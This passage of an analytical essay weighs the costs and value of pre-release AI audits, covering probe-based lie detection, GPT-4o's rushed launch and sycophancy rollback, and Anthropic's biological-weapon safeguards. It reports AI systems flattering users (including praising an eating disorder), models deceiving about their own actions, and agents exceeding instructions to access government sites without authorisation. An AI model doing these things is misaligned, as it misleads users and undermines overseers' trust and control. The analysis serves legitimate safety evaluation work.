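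An audit at the bottom of the table would be slow as well as expensive. At 85 cents per million tokens, a $10 run uses about 12 million tokens, so the audit's 1.5 million runs would use 18 trillion. That would take a month at 400 million tokens a minute, the limit OpenAI eventually gave METR's investigators. A month's delay would cost $94 million, about six times the price of the runs. The 3,000 runs needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost $30,000. They would take about an hour and a half at the same limit, but 25 days at 1 million tokens a minute. For a test of this size, the token limit the developer sets matters more than the price.

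Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how people will use the model and how much harm each failure does. If a company's agents handle a million tasks a day, that rate means 1,000 daily failures, which might be tolerable if each is a badly formatted file but not if each is a deleted database.

The number of runs needed also depends on whether failures are counted per run or per response. Anthropic measured some of Mythos Preview's rarest misbehaviour per response, and a run contains many responses. If each run had 100 independent responses, 15,000 runs costing $150,000 would be enough to rule out a failure rate of two or more per million responses. But responses within a run are not independent, so the number of runs needed is likely to be higher.

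The runs also have to resemble real use. Repeating 100 scenarios 30 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if an agent's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, they provide little more information than 100 runs would. At the half-hour per scenario assumed earlier, writing 3,000 different scenarios would cost $300,000, ten times as much as running them.

A judge model that reads the transcripts adds its own errors. If it catches half the failures, the evaluator needs twice as many runs to get the same bound on the failure rate. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 runs that had no failure, 1.5 million such runs produce 1,500 false alarms, and checking them at ten minutes each takes 250 hours.

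Evaluators need fewer runs if they test situations that make a failure more likely. If a broken tool made a two-in-a-million failure 100 times more common, 15,000 runs with broken tools would probably reveal it. This requires a good guess about the cause. For reversible failures that nobody has thought of, monitoring real use is usually more practical.

### Trading access, data and compute

Deeper access to the model, like more tests, may make an audit more accurate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one resource could replace another. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, or probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how many parameters it had. They trained it 64 times for each combination, with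 different random choices each time.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most | Could another resource replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe | Deeper access rarely helped |
| Detect a developer reporting the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access | No, when the probe saw only yes-or-no answers |
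| Decide whether a reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer | Partly, by more transcripts |

The first result makes sense because a gap in predictions shows up in the model's outputs, so an auditor can detect it with enough of them. In the second task, the dishonest developer chooses a plausible answer, so a bare yes or no contains no clue, and the probe did no better than chance however many queries it had. Its accuracy improved when it was given the model's raw score and then its hidden layers, including the one nearest the input.

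For lie detection, the researchers measured the chance that the probe would rank a random lie above a random honest reply, where 50% is guessing. The average was 90% with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, and 92% with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output. Access to one layer therefore helped slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Labeling those extra transcripts would cost about $97,000 if an expert needed ten minutes for each, which gives a developer and an auditor a rough figure to negotiate over. Using both the layer and all 3,000 transcripts raised the average to 98%. Deeper layers added a percentage point or less each, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 3.5 points.

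The trade-off between the number of transcripts and access to hidden layers differed between models. For Mistral's model, more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers, and deeper layers continued to help. A regulator that based its access rules on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The good results also depended on testing the probes on the type of lie they had trained on. With full access and all the data, they scored 99% on that type but only 67% on new types, so an auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception can't count on 99%. Additional training transcripts often lowered the score on new types, probably because the probes learned details specific to the first type.

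The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, far simpler than a modern AI model. The study measured compute as the size of the probe, so the results don't show whether access could replace the long agent runs that UK AISI found necessary. The main comparisons used the best of 64 results on the test data, which makes the probes look more accurate than a single auditor should expect. The study gives good reason to specify access, data and compute together, but its estimates of how much of one can replace another shouldn't go straight into a contract or a law.

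### Who can afford these tests

Hugging Face estimates that training a leading language model costs $50 million to $100 million, and the table uses the upper figure. No developer has published the cost of a day's delay, so the last column again assumes $3 million a day.

| Test of one model | Cost | Share of a $100 million training run | Delay that costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the nine-benchmark bill | $4,400 | 0.004% | 2 minutes |
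| The same, with eight repeats | $35,600 | 0.04% | 17 minutes |
| 3,000 runs at $10 | $30,000 | 0.03% | 14 minutes |
| 1.5 million runs at $10 | $15 million | 15% | 5 days |

A leading model costs more than average to test, but even ten times the first three prices would be small for a large developer, which also pays its own computing costs instead of list prices. Money seriously limits such a company only when it tries to rule out extremely rare failures. For other tests, a small token budget saves the developer very little, unless it is short of computing capacity or time before the launch.

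The same prices can stop an academic project. Hugging Face notes that one run of a leading model through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829, more than some graduate students' yearly travel budget. Testing an agent on PaperBench, where it must reproduce machine-learning research, costs about $9,500, so comparing six models with three runs each would cost around $170,000.

Researchers could save money by sharing their transcripts. A developer, a university and an outside auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same tasks, then publish only a score. Hugging Face estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks. But sharing does little for an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company has results to share.

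Public institutes have budgets between those of universities and developers. An institute that gave 20 models a year 3,000 long runs each would spend $600,000, about the cost of one and a half full-time experts at $200 an hour. Ruling out failures as rare as two in a million for the same 20 models would cost $300 million. UK AISI already describes the computing needed for thorough tests as a practical problem for many evaluators, with some tests using hundreds of millions of tokens and faster releases leaving less time to run them. Developers can cover part of the cost with free credits, but then the company being audited decides how large the test can be.

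## Two GPT-4o releases in which testing did not change the date

OpenAI could easily afford to test GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. But it launched the model in May 2024 on a date its leaders refused to move. In April 2025 it released an update that some of its testers had doubts about, and withdrew it within days.

### The launch of May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google was due to announce new AI products at its developer conference. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google. According to one anonymous source in the article, safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier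 launches at their request, but this time she told them the date could not change.

The Washington Post had described part of this in July 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. It reported that testers had a single week to complete the tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's new rules for catastrophic risks. Before those tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party. One person complained to the Post that nobody yet knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

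OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bill of $300,000 would equal 2.4 hours of delay at the $3 million a day assumed earlier.

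A week was short by OpenAI's earlier standards. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, the previous major model, and found dangerous capabilities two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

One result came too late to affect the launch. Kahn and colleagues' source said that testing was not entirely finished or verified at launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. The researcher told colleagues that the model might deserve a "high" rating, when OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy only models rated "medium" or below. OpenAI attributed the finding to a flaw in the later tests. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published 12 weeks after the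 launch, rates persuasion as borderline medium. Repeating the test before the launch would have made sense with a score that close to the limit. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers (Fortune, 2025).

Under the decision rule, even a free, instant and perfect audit is worth nothing if its alarm can change neither the launch date nor the version that ships. But in April 2024, OpenAI's preparedness team agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Suppose switching would have cost $50 million in lost sales and publicity. With the invented figures used earlier, an audit that catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound models would then be worth almost $29 million before costs, even with a fixed launch date.

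The fallback could help only if an alarm came before the launch. None did, so we cannot know whether OpenAI's leaders would have kept to the plan. They held back some audio and video features for further safety work, and outside testers kept working until late June. The need for testing therefore changed which features users received in May, but not the launch date.

### What changed in April 2025

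By May 2025 OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the last one, in April, went wrong. In the final stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave the model newer data.

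Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how the problem can arise. Let the main signal score an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6. Two new signals each score the honest answer at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight given to new signals, an answer's reward is

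R = (1 − w) × main score + w × new score.

With either new signal alone, at a weight of 0.15, the honest answer scores higher than the flattering one, 0.74 to 0.645. With both, their combined weight w is 0.30 and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, a problem that a team testing each change separately would miss.

### Good scores and an uneasy feeling

OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the combined model and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI then A/B tested the chosen candidates by giving them to small groups of users and comparing their reactions. A version known internally as HH did best.

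| Part of the review | Result for HH | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests of ability, conversation and personality | Generally good | Favoured release |
| A/B test | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily | Persuaded OpenAI to release it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI overrode their doubts |
| Safety tests, aimed mostly at malicious users | Among the best of the candidates | Could have blocked the release |
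| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

OpenAI considered holding the update because of the experts' doubts but gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how specific the doubts were. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific suspicion that it could have tested before the release.

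The A/B test was poor evidence against that suspicion, because people often like flattery. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked HH. Training had also rewarded answers that users rated highly, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to please them.

### Five days in public

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and the model responded by celebrating the hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI said the update could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

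By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, so it ended on Tuesday, April 29, about five days after the first users received the update. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

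### A cheap test and a rule for using it

A sycophancy test would have cost about as much as four minutes of delay. A researcher could write 100 bad business plans, present each one to the old and new versions as the user's own idea, and ask them to judge it. If the old version praised 20% of the plans and the new one 40%, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Writing the plans would take a week and cost $8,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier, and running the test would add a few dollars.

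Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI had recently told its staff and users, in the published principles for its models, that ChatGPT should avoid sycophancy. OpenAI was working on sycophancy tests but had not made them part of the release process.

Even with a test score, OpenAI would have needed to agree beforehand on how to act on it. Otherwise, decision-makers could have set the score aside in favour of the A/B results, as they did with the experts' impressions. OpenAI already ran tests for deception and invented facts, but used them mostly to track progress and seldom to block a launch.

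The experts' doubts might have been enough to justify a delay without a new test. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not plan to announce it, so waiting would probably have cost much less than in May 2024. If another week had cost $3 million and a failed update $60 million, a 5% chance of a serious flaw would have justified the wait. The experts' job was to judge the model's tone, so their unease could reasonably have raised the estimated chance to 5%.

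### OpenAI's promise to block launches

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including problems with deception, reliability or personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or based on testers' judgement, and even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

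The commercial pressure remained after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. GPT-5 was less likely to validate users, and in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had done very well on measures that included daily return.

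The best evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise came in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but in internal tests it was more deceptive than the model before it and was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

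These were behavioural faults, and deception was on the list from May 2025. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier slowdown that summer, which concerned the model's capabilities. OpenAI released that model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, after strengthening its protections against harmful hacking, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

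It is hard to say how much the 2025 promise contributed to the cancellation. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. The industry was calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Another scandal would have been unusually damaging, and waiting may have been less of a competitive disadvantage than usual. The decision shows that internal behavioural tests can now stop a major release at OpenAI, but a single case under so much public pressure doesn't show that they would do so under less.

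OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next model in the series, is dated November 17, 17 to 47 days after any October launch of GPT-6.1. At $3 million a day, the wait caused by the cancellation would have cost $51 million to $141 million.

### When a rollback can replace an audit

Some faults appear only in real use, and a company that can withdraw a model quickly may learn more by releasing it than by testing it for another month. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying in 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." OpenAI calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the company was leaning towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible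 evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025).

The decision rule supports the approach for some harms. If a flaw does h dollars of damage a day, the company withdraws the model after t days, and the damage that remains afterwards is I, then

L = ht + I.

If an update that makes the model flatter users costs $5 million a day for four days and does no lasting damage, L is $20 million. With a 2% chance of such a flaw, the expected loss is $400,000, so even a perfect audit would justify only about three hours of delay. The $8,000 sycophancy test would still be worthwhile, because it could run alongside other work and would recover its cost if it caught one in 50 such flaws.

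A gradual release makes the rollback safer. If OpenAI had given HH to 1% of its users for a week, a few million people would have received it instead of hundreds of millions. But the company would still have had to look for the right fault, since its A/B test had already given HH to a small group without revealing the problem.

Rollback also requires a sound version to return to. OpenAI went back to an update from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had protested loudly about HH, but they may complain little about a milder fault that they enjoy.

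Some damage is permanent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot be attributed to HH in particular, which was in use for only a few days, but they show that I can be large for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, some of them in distress. If I were $500 million in the example, the expected loss would rise to $10.4 million, and a perfect audit could justify more than three days of delay.

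Withdrawing a model also cannot undo the harm if it has already given someone instructions for a weapon or if an agent has stolen data. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model at all, because users keep their copies. OpenAI twice delayed its open-weight model in the summer of 2025, and Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

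## Claude Opus 4 and the choice to add safeguards without a final verdict

Rolling back a model can't undo a biological attack, so a developer has to deal with that risk before release. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it didn't know whether the model could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon. It released the model with stronger protections than any earlier Claude model had, and continued testing.

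### The threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's protections to its abilities. Every Claude model before Opus 4 had the baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

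The policy requires Anthropic to apply the higher standard if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic may also apply the higher standard when it is unsure whether the model needs it.

Anthropic began preparing safeguards for Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was safely below the threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then decided to protect its next frontier model even if it had not established a need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them.

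### What the tests could not settle

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test is fairly easy, so a model that fails it is probably not dangerous. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is good evidence of danger, but it usually requires a trial with human participants. The company tested Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 together.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
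|---|---|---|---|
| Novices write a plan for acquiring a weapon, with or without the model | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
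| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line | Above the line |
| Three days of probing by biosecurity specialists | No fixed line | Substantially more risk in some steps | Some improvement, but not enough to matter |

The results for Opus 4 were mixed. It scored above the rule-in threshold on one virology task and below it on the other. It scored well below the threshold on the weapons questions, but Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. The questions with images were no longer informative, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on them.

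The planning trial had groups of only eight to ten people, who worked for up to two days. The control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. If the control group's true score had been 20%, the uplift would have been 3.15 times, above the acceptable level. Halving the margins would take about four times as many people. Even then, the trial would measure how well people wrote plans, which is only part of making a weapon. Every participant's plan also contained critical errors.

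A developer can rule out the danger from a weak model within days, because the model fails the easy tests. A model near the threshold passes some of them, so the developer needs larger and more realistic trials. For Opus 4, ruling out the danger had become harder than guarding against it, and the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution and said the company might remove it if further testing showed that the model did not need it. They kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Testing spared the company from adding the new safeguards to Sonnet 4, although the model's virology scores were in the uncertain middle range and the planning trial had used an earlier, probably weaker version.

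This decision concerned misuse, and was separate from Apollo's advice against deploying an early snapshot of Opus 4 because of its deceptive behaviour.

### What the safeguards cost

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers that blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and exempted some vetted organisations from certain blocks.

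Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy a terabyte, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic's announcement does not include the cost of these controls.

The classifiers' drawbacks are better known. The research version increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 sampled conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic reduced false alarms before deploying the classifiers.

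In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare that generation with its probe-based successor, which uses less compute. They ran the successor on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and its probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to a larger classifier.

| Cost | Research version, early 2025 | Previous generation, in the 2026 comparison | New system, 2026 |
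|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing, as a share of the model's own | 23.7% | Not stated | About 1% |
| Extra computing, relative to the previous generation | Not stated | 100% | 3.5% |
| Refusals | 0.38 points more | 0.073% of traffic | 0.05% of traffic |

Most of the fall in refusals therefore seems to have come before the redesign, which mainly reduced the computing needed. If running a model costs $100 million a year, the research version would add $23.7 million and the new system about $1 million.

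An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests, but if most of those refusals affect a few thousand biologists, the model may be nearly useless to them. This became a larger problem in 2026, when Anthropic extended its biological safeguards for Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went to a weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

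### The decision rule when the developer protects by default

The earlier examples assumed that a developer would ship unless an audit raised an alarm. Now let H be the cost of safeguards, say $20 million, instead of the cost of holding the model back. The other invented figures stay the same: a 2% chance of a serious danger, a loss of $2 billion, an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The expected loss without safeguards is $40 million, so the developer pays for the safeguards.

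An alarm now changes nothing, because the safeguards are already there. Only a clean result can change the decision, by persuading the developer to remove them. The audit gives a clean result with probability

(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s) = 0.931 + 0.004 = 0.935.

Each clean result saves $20 million. But in 0.4% of all cases the model is dangerous and the audit has missed it, so removing the safeguards costs $2 billion. The audit is worth

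0.935 × $20 million − 0.004 × $2,000 million = $10.7 million.

After the $0.5 million fee, that would justify about three and a half days of delay. Even a perfect audit would be worth only $19.6 million, because it cannot save more than the safeguards cost.

Missed dangers also now matter much more than false alarms, the reverse of the first example. A false alarm means that the developer keeps safeguards it didn't need, which is a modest waste. Even if the false-alarm rate rose to 50%, which made the audit worthless in the first example, the audit would still be worth $1.9 million before the fee. But it has no value unless it catches more than about 53% of dangers.

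The developer also doesn't have to wait for the result. Suppose the $20 million covers a year of safeguards, with the risk spread evenly over the year. A three-month study that begins at launch could still save costs for the remaining nine months, so it would be worth about $8 million without delaying the release. Delaying the launch until the same study finished would cost about $270 million. The strongest practical argument for Anthropic's choice is that the safeguards let it release the model while the slow tests continued.

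As safeguards become cheaper, there is less reason to audit. If all of H had fallen to 3.5% of its former level, as the classifiers' computing cost did, it would be $0.7 million. A clean audit result would then justify removing the safeguards only if the audit caught more than 98% of dangerous models. After accounting for its fee, even a perfect audit could justify only an hour and a half of delay.

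| Cost of protection (H) | Developer's default | Value of the audit before fee and delay |
|---|---|---|
| $0.7 million | Protect | Nothing |
| $20 million | Protect | $10.7 million |
| $40 million | Either | $29.4 million |
| $100 million | Ship without it | $25.5 million |
| $500 million | Ship without it | Nothing |

An audit is most useful when the burden of adding safeguards is about equal to the expected loss without them, because the developer then has the least reason to prefer either choice. When one is far larger than the other, no result from this audit would change the developer's decision.

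All of this assumes the safeguards remove the danger completely. If they prevented half the expected loss, they would save $20 million, exactly what they cost. A developer also has to keep testing the safeguards, because Anthropic's testers and outside participants found a few ways around its classifiers. The company says it could fix these weaknesses.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Stronger evidence about novices came from a randomised trial that began a month after Opus 4's release. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Opus 4 with its safety classifiers switched off.

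The participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks, such as growing cells, that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to find the right materials in a list that included irrelevant ones. Most of the staff, including those who judged the results, didn't know who had used AI. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025.

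Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. It may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and AI users generally got further through the steps of each task. When the tasks were pooled, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

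The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose a dangerous model would double a novice's odds. The trial would find no significant effect 64% of the time for such a model, and about 95% of the time for a harmless one. Finding no effect therefore lowers the chance of danger only from 2% to about 1.4%. The expected loss is still $27 million, so under the decision rule the developer should keep its $20 million safeguards. If only a tripling of the odds counted as dangerous, the chance would fall to about 0.6%, and the developer could remove them. If the safeguards cost $0.7 million, it should keep them under either definition of danger. Hong and colleagues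 warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since later models and more practised users may do better.

The participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, which would cost roughly $450,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. Eight weeks of delay would cost $168 million. The researchers published their results on February 18, 2026, almost nine months after Opus 4 launched. By then Anthropic had released at least five newer models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Participants had used none of these except Opus 4.1, and that only in the trial's last week. A study like this can inform a developer's general view of how much AI helps novices, but it takes far too long to guide the decision to release a particular model.

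### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a shift from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall risk assessments. The company still uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. CB-1 closely resembles the old ASL-3 threshold, and Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, according to *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes.

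The uncertainty is now about CB-2. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached it but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, it treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had developed for Fable 5.

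In November the company placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise in which participants, some in expert teams, had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered, a skill that developing a new weapon would require.

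Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed it. For Opus 4, the company had at least published thresholds of 2.8 and 5 times the control group's score. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2, which used to cover help for expert teams with moderate resources and now covers whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet.

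### Does precaution let measurement lapse?

If a company will apply safeguards whatever its tests find, it has less reason to test well. gentic.news makes a version of this objection. It notes that Anthropic protected Mythos 5 against both kinds of weapon although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. The site argues that when proof of danger is hard to obtain, gaps in measurement make it easier to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. It suggests intermediate warning levels that would require caution sooner.

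There are some signs of such a lapse. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its biological testing concentrated on ruling out ASL-4, and the remaining ASL-3 tests were automated. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the CB-2 judgement depended mostly on exercises with people. The newest automated CB-2 test it identified was from May 2026, three months and several models earlier.

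The decision rule would encourage this neglect because it leaves out what a company learns about its next model by testing the current one. Anthropic had safeguards ready for Opus 4 because it had tested Sonnet 3.7 and noticed the trend. Without measurements, Anthropic also can't tell biologists whether the blocks on their work are necessary.

The reply is that testing depends on a few experts, whose time is better used on thresholds that no simple safeguard covers. A classifier can refuse an amateur's questions about known weapons without affecting most users. A skilled team working on something new may ask questions that look like ordinary research, and a filter broad enough to stop them would block much legitimate biology. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted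 scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The company also lets approved biomedical organisations use Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model's real abilities matter more for those users because the safeguards restrict them less.

The reply is mostly convincing. At the higher threshold, protection might cost $100 million in lost business instead of $0.7 million, and on the figures above an audit would again be worth about $25 million. Anthropic also hasn't abandoned the lower threshold, since it was still running automated tests for CB-1 on Mythos Preview in April 2026. Repeating such tests on each new model takes little expert time, but another eight-week trial for CB-1 would be much harder to justify unless the company were seriously considering removing the safeguards.

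## Government holds and legal minimum times for testing

Anthropic itself decided which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed and when to launch it, but in June 2026 the US government intervened in two launches. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. Government researchers tested both models, but there is no public evidence that the results determined when either became available. Legal minimum testing times could make such decisions more predictable, but most existing laws require disclosure and set no minimum.

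### Eighteen days of export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners, on June 9. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

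On the afternoon of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

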